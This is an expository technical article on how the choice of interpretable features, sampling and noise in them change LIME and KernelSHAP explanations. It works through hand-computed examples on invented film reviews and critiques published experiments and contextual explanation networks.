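# How the choice of interpretable features, and noise in them, changes local linear explanations

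## What a local linear explanation is and what can change it

A local linear explanation accounts for one prediction of a complex machine-learning model by giving a weight to each of a few features that a person can understand. If a classifier has labelled a film review as positive, the features might be the words of the review, with a large positive weight on "superb" and a small negative one on "slow". The explanation is local because it describes the model's behaviour only around that input. It is linear because it adds up the weights of the features that are present. People use such explanations for neural networks and other large models because nobody can tell why these models made a prediction by reading their millions of parameters.

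Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for producing local linear explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to send the model inputs and collect its outputs, without seeing inside it. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguished the model's own inputs from the interpretable features, which are the quantities that receive the weights. For example, a text classifier may run on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, while its explanation uses the words themselves. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, warn that the choice of interpretable features is often arbitrary and may significantly affect the explanation, even though the prediction stays the same.

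### One film review, step by step

Suppose a classifier gives this invented review a 0.92 probability of being positive: "A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is superb too." The settings below are LIME's defaults for text, as described in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020).

LIME first fixes the interpretable features, which for text are the distinct words, and this review has eleven of them. Each feature is 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent, so the full review is a row of eleven ones.

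Next LIME switches features off at random. It draws a number from one to eleven, each equally likely, and then picks that many words. Suppose it draws two and picks "slow" and "superb". The classifier takes text, not a row of ones and zeros, so LIME turns the pattern back into text by deleting those words. It deletes both occurrences of "superb" because they are one feature. This leaves "A start, but the acting is and the ending is too", which is ungrammatical, but the classifier can still score it. An altered copy like this is called a perturbation. LIME sends it to the classifier, records the output (0.55, say), and repeats the procedure, 5,000 times by default.

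It then fits a linear model to the 5,000 pairs of pattern and output, with more influence for perturbations close to the original. This simple model is the surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{(z,z')\in \mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the original review and $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question. Each $z$ is a perturbation, $z'$ is its row of ones and zeros, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of all of them. $G$ is the family of linear models $g(z')=w_0+w_1z'_1+\dots+w_dz'_d$, where $d$ is the number of features, $w_0$ is a constant and the other $w$'s are the weights. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one perturbation, and $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much that error counts. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, and $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate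 with the lowest total.

The closeness weight is an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the original and the perturbation and $\sigma$ is a width that sets how fast the weight falls off. In the default code for text, $D$ works out as one minus the square root of the share of distinct words that remain, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.125. A perturbation that loses two of the eleven words therefore counts with a weight of 0.93, and one that loses eight with 0.16. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

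Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to $K$ features by setting the penalty $\Omega$ to zero if at most $K$ features have non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so they first select $K$ with Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. Without this selection, the default code only mildly penalizes large weights, and Mardaoui and Garreau consider this penalty negligible with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words.

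Suppose "superb" has a weight of 0.30. Then the surrogate's output is 0.30 higher with the word than without it, whichever other words are present. This holds for the classifier only as far as the surrogate agrees with it. Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons the two may disagree. The classifier may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no weighted sum fits it. Or the features may be unable to express what the classifier does. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches of the image cannot explain that label.

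### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which shares out a prediction among the features by Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order; a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins. Eleven words already give 2,048 subsets to evaluate, and the number doubles with each further word. KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression instead. It fits a linear model to on/off features by weighted squared error, as LIME does, but without a complexity penalty and with the weight

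$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)},$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $k$ the number switched on. With four features, a pattern with one or three of them on has a weight of 0.25, and a pattern with two on has 0.125. KernelSHAP thus gives most weight to nearly full and nearly empty patterns, whereas LIME's weight only falls as more features go off.

At $k=0$ and $k=M$ the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. In practice, the surrogate must match the model exactly when every feature is off and when every feature is on. If the classifier gives an empty review 0.50 and the full review 0.92, the surrogate's eleven weights must add up to the difference, 0.42. LIME has no such rule, so its surrogate can miss the original prediction. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, point out that different weightings in the same regression lead to different coefficients.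 The two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction and features, even when both are applied correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the more general point that every method of this family rests on assumptions, such as what an absent feature means, and that an explanation has meaning only relative to them.

### Words, image patches and value ranges

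For images, LIME's default features are superpixels (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels). In the default version described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), an algorithm called Quickshift groups the pixels by colour and position, typically into about a hundred patches. To make each perturbed image, LIME switches off each patch independently with probability 1/2, filling it with its own average colour. It makes 1,000 perturbed images by default.

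The coin tosses affect what "local" means. With a hundred patches, almost every perturbation hides between 35 and 65 of them, and the default kernel gives such images weights from roughly 0.74 down to 0.26. So the surrogate is fitted mostly to images with about half their patches hidden, and images with only two or three missing have almost no influence on it.

LIME perturbs tables differently because a value such as a person's age can't be deleted. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, by default, LIME divides each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the reference data. Each interpretable feature records whether a value lies in the same range as the original value. To make a perturbation, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random for each column, then draws a value from it, so on average three quarters of the columns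 land in a different range. The default kernel is also very wide here, so a row that shares no range with the original still has a weight of about 0.51.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that this scheme loses information. Suppose the ranges are below 5, from 5 up to 7, and 7 or more, and the value to explain is 6.5. The feature is then 1 for any value in the middle range and 0 for both 3 and 40, although the model may treat 3 and 40 quite differently. A pattern of ones and zeros determines exactly one text, or one image once the fill colour is chosen, but for a table it determines only a set of possible rows, from which LIME has to sample.

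### Four sources of change

Two explanations of the same prediction may differ for several reasons. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, groups most of them under the "stability issue", which covers changes in the input, the perturbation process, the sampling and the underlying model. The survey adds that a user may not know where the instability comes from. Four sources are worth distinguishing.

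| Source of change | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different features | The list of interpretable features, or what "off" means for them | The model, its input and its output |
| Feature noise | The values of the interpretable features, by random error | The model, its input and its output |
| Input noise | The input that the model itself receives, by a small amount | The model; its output stays nearly the same |
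| Sampling noise | The random draw of perturbations | Everything else |

Different features come first because they change the task itself. Someone could explain the film review by its words, by pairs of neighbouring words or by its two halves on either side of "but". Sokol and Flach write that the set of features "defines the question that the explanation answers", and two explanations with different features may both be right. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that dividing an image differently changes the meaning of each region, the number of weights to estimate, and how plausible the image looks with a region masked.

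Interpretable features can be noisy only if they have values separate from the model's input. Al-Shedivat and colleagues allow such features, and one of their examples pairs satellite photographs with answers to a household survey. A model might predict poverty from the photographs alone, while the explanation uses the survey answers. If an interviewer records the wrong answer about the water supply, the photograph and the prediction don't change, but the surrogate has to reproduce that prediction from a false value.

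Input noise reaches the model. Altering a few pixels may shift the predicted probabilities slightly without changing the predicted class, and the model may behave differently around the new input, so some of the change in the explanation can be correct. Sampling noise changes neither the model nor the input, so the changes it causes in the explanation don't reflect a change in the model's behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by their closeness to the input, but later authors found that repeated runs often give different explanations.

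The different sources of change need different remedies. Using more perturbations reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct a wrong survey answer or fix a feature that merges two important regions. The sources also interact. Dividing an image more finely means estimating more weights from the same number of perturbations, so changing the features usually changes the sampling noise too. Comparing two sets of features therefore requires repeated runs with each, to estimate how much of the difference chance alone would produce, with the kernel width and the number of perturbations held fixed.

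### Measuring agreement, and a word with several meanings

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's output matches the model's. A common measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's outputs across the perturbations that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than a constant. Telnoff and colleagues regard an explanation with a value near 0 as unreliable.

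Consistency is agreement between explanations of the same prediction when only the features, their noise or the random draw has changed. Repeatability is the narrower case in which only the random draw differs between runs. Many researchers measure this agreement by Spearman rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same features and runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. It does not detect changes in the size of the weights that leave the ranking the same. It also requires both explanations to use the same features. To compare an explanation based on eleven words with one based on two half-sentences, for example, one would first have to add up the word weights within each half or find another way to express both explanations in a shared set of features.

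High fidelity does not guarantee consistency, since two surrogates with different features can both match the model well. Consistency does not guarantee fidelity either, because a method could return the same list of words for a review on every run even if the list had nothing to do with the classifier.

Papers on local explanations use "consistent" to mean different things. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, call an explanation consistent with the model when its output equals the model's, $g_x(z)=f(x)$, where $x$ is the model's input and $z$ the interpretable features. This is fidelity at a single point. Telnoff and colleagues mean the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, also mean agreement between runs, but measure it with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement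 to 1 for complete agreement. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, require identical explanations for identical inputs and use "continuity" for similar explanations of similar inputs, which separates the effects of sampling noise from those of input noise. Lundberg and Lee use consistency to compare two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its weight must not be lower in the second. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses the word to mean that inputs with the same explanation should receive the same prediction.

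The difference between the first two senses is the most likely to mislead. One surrogate could reach 0.92 for the film review by giving a large weight to "superb", and another, built on different features, could reach the same value through the half-sentence before "but". Al-Shedivat and colleagues' definition would count both as consistent, although they would give a reader conflicting ideas of what made the review positive.

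## A worked example: one prediction, three features, several explanations

Take an invented review of three words, "Must see. Funny.", and a classifier simple enough to work out by hand. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be 1 when "must", "see" and "funny" are present and 0 when they are absent. The classifier's probability that the review is positive is

$$f=0.2+0.6\,z_1z_2+0.1\,z_3.$$

An empty review scores 0.2. "Funny" adds 0.1, and "must see" adds 0.6, but only if both "must" and "see" are present. The full review therefore scores 0.9, and each explanation below explains that score.

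Three words have only eight on/off patterns, so the surrogate can use all of them instead of a random sample, which rules out sampling noise. At first, we assume all eight have equal weight.

| must | see | funny | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
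| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The last column comes from least squares, which picks the constant $w_0$ and the weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ with the smallest total squared error. Setting the derivative for each of the four numbers to zero gives four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}8w_0+4w_1+4w_2+4w_3&=3.2\\4w_0+4w_1+2w_2+2w_3&=2.2\\4w_0+2w_1+4w_2+2w_3&=2.2\\4w_0+2w_1+2w_2+4w_3&=1.8\end{aligned}$$

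The right-hand side of the first equation is the sum of all eight outputs. The right-hand sides of the other three are the sums of the outputs with "must", "see" and "funny" present, respectively. Subtracting half the first equation from each of the others gives $2w_1=0.6$, $2w_2=0.6$ and $2w_3=0.2$. The weights are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and substituting them into the first equation gives $w_0=0.05$.

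For the full review, the surrogate returns 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.75, which is 0.15 too low. Its predictions for the other seven patterns are also off by 0.15, some too high and some too low, and its R-squared is 0.68. More perturbations would not help, because no weighted sum of the three words can reproduce a product.

*Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 paper on removal-based explanations, proves that equal weighting always produces Banzhaf values, a concept from cooperative game theory. A feature's Banzhaf value is the average change in the output when the feature is added to each subset of the other features. "Must" can be added to four subsets. Adding it raises the output by 0.6 for the two that contain "see" and leaves it unchanged for the other two, so the average is 0.3.

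### Merging two of the words

If we treat "must see" as one feature, its two words are either both present or both absent, which leaves four patterns. On these, the classifier's output is 0.2, plus 0.6 if the phrase is present, plus 0.1 if "funny" is present. Because this is already a weighted sum, the surrogate has weights 0.6 and 0.1 and matches the classifier exactly, including the output of 0.9 when both features are present.

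Merging "see" with "funny" works less well. The classifier returns 0.2 for the empty review, 0.2 for "must" alone, 0.3 for "see funny" and 0.9 for the full review. The average output is 0.55 with "must" and 0.25 without it, a difference of 0.3. For the merged pair, the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, a difference of 0.4. The surrogate again has a constant of 0.05 and returns 0.75 for the full review.

| Features | Weights | Constant | Output for the full review |
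|---|---|---|---|
| must, see, funny | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| must see, funny | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| must, see funny | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three rows are correct least-squares fits, but they measure different effects. With separate words as features, the weights measure how much each word changes the output on average, across samples with and without the other words. With "must see" as a unit, its weight measures the effect of removing the whole phrase. The last row measures the effect of removing everything after "must" at once, which few readers would think to ask about. Someone who saw only the top weight would name "must" and "see" jointly from the first row, "must see" from the second, and "see funny" from the third.

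Only the explanation in the second row fits exactly, because one of its features contains the whole interaction (the part of the output that depends on two words together). But it covers only the four patterns in which "must" and "see" are both present or both absent, so it can't show that "must" adds nothing without "see".

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) illustrate the general difficulty with a person who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee, and who would accept that it is a spider only on learning that it has both eight legs and no wings. They ask whether the belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both. A list with one weight per feature cannot show that the belief changes only when both features do.

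With equal weighting, a merged pair always gets the sum of its two separate weights, as with 0.3 + 0.3 and 0.3 + 0.1 here. The rule can fail when three or more features are merged at once. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a weight of 1. If the shape crosses $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the kernel is wide. Two superpixels get a half each, but four get an eighth each, which adds up to only 0.5, while the four merged into one would get 1. The weights don't depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains, so even a sliver in a neighbouring superpixel halves the weight of the main one. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 perturbations a run, the weights agreed with their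 predictions.

### What the closeness weights change

LIME gives more weight to patterns with more features present. With three features, its default kernel for text and images gives a weight of 1 to the pattern with all three present, 0.76 to each pattern with two, 0.24 to each pattern with one, and almost 0 to the empty pattern. The table compares this weighting with others, assuming that each pattern comes up equally often, as it does when LIME keeps or removes each image patch with equal probability.

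| Patterns that count | must | see | funny | Output for the full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equally | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| All eight, with LIME's default kernel | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Full review and those missing one word | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Empty review and single words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All eight, with KernelSHAP's weights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

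The third and fourth rows follow from two results in *Explaining by Removing*. If only the full pattern and those missing one feature count, each weight is the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. Removing either "must" or "see" lowers the output by 0.6, so both words get a weight of 0.6, and the constant has to be −0.4 to compensate. If only the empty pattern and those with a single feature count, each weight is the rise in output when that feature is added to the empty pattern. Neither "must" nor "see" raises the output alone, so both get a weight of 0. KernelSHAP gives the same three weights as equal counting, but its constant is 0.2, so the weights and constant add up to 0.9, as the method requires.

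A narrower kernel moves LIME towards the third row, but the kernel can be too narrow. In *Explaining the Explainer*, their first analysis of LIME for tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out that with a very small width, only the perturbations with every feature on keep any influence, so the surrogate becomes a constant.

The weights also depend on how often LIME switches each feature off. The equal-weight case assumes that each word is present half the time. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) credits this case to the mathematicians Hammer and Holzman and generalizes it to other probabilities. If "see" were present in nine perturbations out of ten, independently of the other words, the weight of "must" would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

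When "must see" is a single feature, its weight is 0.6 and the weight of "funny" is 0.1 in every row of the table. The surrogate can then match the classifier everywhere, so there are no errors for the kernel to weight. In general, the kernel affects the explanation only to the extent that a surrogate using the chosen features can't fit the classifier.

### Leaving a feature out

A surrogate can leave out "see" even though the perturbations still switch it on and off. LIME does this whenever a user asks for fewer features than the text has words. If all eight patterns count equally, the weights of "must" and "funny" stay at 0.3 and 0.1. The constant rises from 0.05 to 0.20 because it absorbs the average contribution of "see", and the surrogate's output for the full review falls to 0.60. If the perturbations never switch "see" off, the classifier instead behaves as 0.2 + 0.6$z_1$ + 0.1$z_3$,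 and the weight of "must" is 0.6.

The weights of "must" and "funny" did not change because, across the eight patterns, the presence of "see" is independent of the other two words. Omitting a feature can change the weights of features correlated with it. Suppose that, in the version with the phrase as one feature $m$, $m$ and "funny" are each present half the time, and are both present or both absent in four perturbations out of five. If the explanation leaves out $m$, the weight of "funny" is the difference between two averages. When "funny" is present, $m$ is also present in 80% of cases, so the average output is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. When "funny" is absent, $m$ is present in only 20% of cases, so the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The weight of "funny" rises from 0.10 to 0.46, although the classifier still adds only 0.1 for it.

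*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook by Peng Ding, calls the regression with all the features the long regression and the one without some of them the short regression. The difference in the remaining weights is known as omitted-variable bias. For this case,

$$\tilde w_3=w_3+\delta\,w_m,\qquad \delta=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(m,z_3)}{\operatorname{var}(z_3)},$$

where $\tilde w_3$ is the weight of "funny" in the short regression, $w_3$ and $w_m$ are the long-regression weights of "funny" and the phrase, and $\delta$ is the slope from regressing the missing feature on the one that stays. Here $\delta$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the two features were in opposite states four times out of five, $\delta$ would be −0.6 and "funny" would get −0.26. A reader would conclude that the word counts against the review.

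Such correlations come from the world in survey data, but in LIME they come largely from how it draws its perturbations. For images, LIME uses a separate coin toss to keep or remove each patch, so the patches are independent. For text, it first draws how many words to delete, which makes the words correlated. In an eleven-word text, a word is kept in 60% of the perturbations that keep a particular other word, but in only 33% of those that delete it. A surrogate that included only one of the two words would therefore add 27% of the omitted word's weight to the weight of the one it kept, before any closeness weighting.

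The closeness weights also create correlation between features that LIME switches on and off independently. With three features, the default kernel gives most influence to patterns with one word missing, so when one word is missing, the others are more likely to be present. The weighted correlation between any two features is −0.17.

### Noise drawn afresh for each perturbation

A feature can also stay in the surrogate with the wrong value. Keep the phrase and "funny" as the two features, make them independent again, and count all patterns equally. The classifier receives the true text, but the surrogate sees $m+u$ instead of $m$, where $u$ is a random error with mean zero, drawn anew for each perturbation and unrelated to anything else. A regression weight on a feature that is independent of the others equals its covariance with the output divided by its own variance, so

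$$\tilde w_m=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(m+u,f)}{\operatorname{var}(m+u)}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(m,f)}{\operatorname{var}(m)+\operatorname{var}(u)}=w_m\,\frac{\operatorname{var}(m)}{\operatorname{var}(m)+\operatorname{var}(u)}.$$

The noise drops out of the numerator because it is unrelated to the output, but it stays in the denominator because it spreads out the recorded values. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* calls the last fraction the attenuation factor and notes that it is only an approximation in logistic regression. The exact result here therefore depends on the surrogate being linear.

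A feature that is on half the time has a variance of 0.25. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 also has a variance of 0.25, so the factor is one half and the phrase's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the factor is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1 and the weight falls to 0.06. "Funny", still at 0.1, now ranks first, although the classifier has not changed. The weights approach these values as the number of perturbations grows; with a finite number, they would scatter around them.

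The surrogate's fidelity also falls, from an R-squared of 1 to 0.51 and then to 0.12, so a user who checked R-squared would have some warning.

Noise can also increase weights. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, list the belief that it only shrinks them among twelve common errors, because a noisy variable controls poorly for what it measures and, with enough noise, controls for nothing. *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution*, which derives the same shrinkage factor for pollution exposures, also warns that correlation between variables can push an estimate upward. The right half of the table below shows this in the example, with the phrase and "funny" again sharing a state four times out of five.

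| Standard deviation of the noise in "must see" | Independent: must see | Independent: funny | Correlated: must see | Correlated: funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

With correlated features, the moderate noise is enough to reverse the ranking, and the weight of "funny" increases. As the noise grows, that weight approaches 0.46, the value it has when the phrase is missing.

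The simple formula fails under LIME's closeness weights, even when the features are switched independently, because the weights make the features correlated. With the default kernel, computed from the true on/off patterns, noise of 0.5 gives the phrase a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.30. It also moves the weight of "funny" from 0.10 to −0.02, even though the error is entirely in the other feature.

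### One error shared by all the perturbations

The example so far assumes a new error for each perturbation. An error in a survey answer is more likely to stay the same across all of them. Suppose the recorded value of the phrase is too high by 0.5 in the original and in every perturbation, so that the surrogate receives 1.5 for "present" and 0.5 for "absent". The two values still differ by 1, and the classifier's output still changes by 0.6 between them, so the weight stays at 0.6. Only the constant changes, from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, and the surrogate still returns exactly 0.9 for the full review. Weighting the perturbations by closeness doesn't affect this result, because the shift doesn't change their distances from the original.

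High fidelity is therefore not evidence that the recorded value is right. A user who multiplies the weight by the value to find the phrase's contribution will get 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the mistake will not show in the fit. The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments on real classifiers, such as those of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, who gave each data point a single noisy version of its interpretable features.

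This holds only if the error remains when the feature is switched off. If switching it off replaces the recorded value with a clean zero, the surrogate is fitted to the values 1.5 and 0. The output still changes by 0.6, but the feature now changes by 1.5, so the weight drops to 0.4. With an error of −0.5, the feature would change by 0.5 and the weight would be 1.2.

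## Noisy and missing features in digit and film-review classifiers

In the three-word example, noise in a feature could change that feature's weight or be absorbed into the constant, while the classifier's output stayed the same. Al-Shedivat and colleagues ran a similar test on trained neural networks in the workshop paper *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* and the longer *Contextual Explanation Networks*. They corrupted or removed interpretable features, left the classifiers' inputs clean, and checked whether LIME's surrogates agreed with the classifiers. The surrogates agreed at every noise level, and the workshop paper concludes that explanations fitted to a finished model are likely to mislead when the features are poor. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a surrogate can agree with a classifier on one input without using the features at all.

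### Two classifiers and four sets of features

The first classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN) that recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 10,000 test images. The second was an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, and it classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

For each classifier, Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried two sets of interpretable features. They represented each digit either as the 400 grey values of a copy scaled down to 20 by 20 pixels or as 729 HOG values (histograms of oriented gradients), which record the direction and strength of edges in small blocks of the image. They represented each review either as a count of each word in a fixed vocabulary or as the share of each topic in the review. A separate statistical model produced the topics by grouping words that tend to occur together, such as "laughs", "hilarious"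 and "jokes".

In the noise test, the researchers added zero-mean Gaussian noise to these features and set its variance to give a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1, the noise varies as much as the feature, and this level halved the weight of "must see" in the worked example. The classifier received the clean image or review, while the explanation used the noisy features. LIME fitted a linear surrogate to the classifier's output, and the researchers recorded how often the surrogate gave the wrong class when applied to the noisy features. In the other test, they kept only a random subset of the features and added no noise.

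Al-Shedivat and colleagues show the results only as curves. LIME's error stayed close to the classifier's own, no matter how much noise they added or how many features they removed. The longer paper describes the noisiest features as "essentially" pure noise.

The CNN misclassifies 0.75% of the digits. A single linear model trained on the clean pixels of all the digits misclassifies 8.00%, and one trained on the HOG values misclassifies 2.98%. LIME's surrogates made about a tenth as many errors with corrupted pixels as the ordinary linear model makes with clean ones. Their accuracy came from the CNN rather than the corrupted pixels, because LIME fits a new surrogate to the CNN's output for every digit.

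On the film reviews, by contrast, the LSTM has an error rate of 13.2%, almost the same as the 13.3% of a single linear model on word counts.

### Matching the output with the constant alone

Let $b_x$ be the constant of the surrogate for an input $x$ with interpretable features $z$. If all the weights are zero and $b_x=f(x)$, the surrogate matches the classifier exactly, even if $z$ is noise or belongs to another image. Any other weights also work, as long as the constant makes up the difference. With 400 pixels, there are 401 numbers to choose (400 weights and the constant) and only one output to match.

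A LIME surrogate can pass the noise test without informative features, even though fitting it to many perturbations, not just the original input, constrains its weights. If the features carry no information about how the output changes, least squares gives them weights near zero, and the constant becomes the weighted average of the outputs. For "Must see. Funny.", that average is 0.53 with LIME's default kernel. The surrogate would therefore still label the review positive, as the classifier does at 0.90, and an error rate would count this as agreement. With equal weighting, the average is 0.40 and the label would be wrong. The average gets closer to $f(x)$ as the perturbations stay closer to the original, so a very local version of LIME would pass the test with no features at all.

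Al-Shedivat and colleagues call the result overfitting. The term usually means that a model fits chance patterns in its data, which can also happen here. A surrogate with 5,000 word counts has 5,001 coefficients, and LIME uses 5,000 perturbations for text by default. If the counts are noisy and the fit has no penalty on the weights, the surrogate can reproduce all 5,000 outputs exactly.

With fewer features, the false fit is only partial. On average, a least-squares regression on $d$ columns of pure noise reaches an R-squared of $d/(n-1)$ on $n$ equally weighted perturbations. With LIME's default of 1,000 perturbed images, that is 0.40 for 400 columns and 0.73 for 729. Many users would take 0.73 for a decent fit. Testing the surrogate on new perturbations would expose the problem, because it would usually predict them less accurately than a constant would.

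The error rates of Al-Shedivat and colleagues can't show how well LIME's surrogates work on new images. The classifier wasn't trained on the test images, but LIME fits a separate surrogate to each one.

The experiment shows that one cannot detect bad features by checking the surrogate's accuracy at the explained input. This matters because people are tempted to trust a surrogate that returns the right answer.

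### What may have happened to the weights

The workshop paper never compares an explanation built on clean features with one built on noisy features for the same digit. It says that a perfectly valid model might have absurd explanations, but gives no example. The error curves don't show whether the most important pixel stayed in first place or fell far down the ranking.

The missing settings make this hard to work out. The appendix to the longer paper lists the layers, dictionary sizes and penalties of Al-Shedivat and colleagues' own networks, but for LIME it gives neither the number of perturbations nor the kernel width. It also doesn't explain how LIME converted altered features back into inputs the classifier could score. This is easy for word counts, since lowering a count means deleting a word, but changed HOG values don't determine an image, and a changed topic share doesn't determine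 a text.

It is also unclear whether the noise stayed the same across all the perturbations of one input. If it did, the worked example suggests that the constant absorbed the error and the weights barely changed, so the explanation would be about as informative as before. If LIME drew new noise for each perturbation, the weights would have shrunk or, with too few perturbations, followed the noise. The error-rate curve could be flat in all of these cases.

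One could test the effect of noise by explaining the same digit with clean and with noisy features and comparing the two lists of weights. Repeating both runs would show how much the weights vary by chance.

The feature-dropping test has the same gap. A surrogate that loses half its pixels can still predict the correct class by adjusting its constant, whatever happens to the weights of the remaining pixels. The explanation also can only include weights for the pixels that were kept. If the random draw removes the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 9, the surrogate will still return "4", and readers will look for the reason among pixels that had little to do with the prediction.

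The noise test also applies to far fewer ordinary uses of LIME than the feature-dropping test. LIME's standard on/off features contain no measurement error, so the noise test matters only for features recorded separately from the input, such as survey answers or a patient's record. Feature dropping happens whenever a user asks for only the ten most important words of a long review. But LIME picks those ten for their effect on the output, while Al-Shedivat and colleagues dropped features at random.

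### Networks that predict through their explanations

Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose a different kind of classifier, the contextual explanation network (CEN). A CEN produces a linear model for each input and uses it to make the prediction, so no separate method is needed to explain that prediction.

This takes two parts, which learn together. One is a dictionary of $K$ linear models, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, each of which assigns weights to the interpretable features. The other is an encoder, which can be the same kind of CNN or LSTM as before. The encoder reads the full input $x$ and gives each dictionary entry a share $\alpha_k(x)$. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. The CEN then mixes the entries in these proportions,

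$$\theta(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(x)\,\theta_k,$$

and applies the resulting linear model to $z$ to get the prediction. For the digits, the dictionary had 64 entries with pixels as features and 256 with HOG values. A penalty on large weights keeps most of the weights at zero, which makes each entry easier to read.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained a CEN to recognize poor clusters of households in Uganda. The encoder took satellite images as input, and the linear models used 65 survey variables. Although the dictionary had 16 linear models, the encoder nearly always selected one of two. An unreliable water supply has a weight of 0.9 in the first, which was selected more often for urban areas, and −0.4 in the second, which was selected more often for rural areas. If the encoder combined the two models with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the weight would be 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.575.

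For film reviews, the longer paper reports that a CEN with topic features usually gives a strongly negative weight to a topic about bad acting and plot, while genre topics almost always get weights close to zero. The paper concludes from this that the CEN has no particular bias for or against a genre. LIME can't support this conclusion as directly, because its weights come from a surrogate and not from the calculation that produced the prediction.

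A CEN's prediction depends on $z$, so damage to $z$ can make the prediction worse. In both tests, the CENs made more errors as the features got worse. Al-Shedivat and colleagues regard this as an advantage over LIME, because the errors warn users about poor features and LIME gives no such warning.

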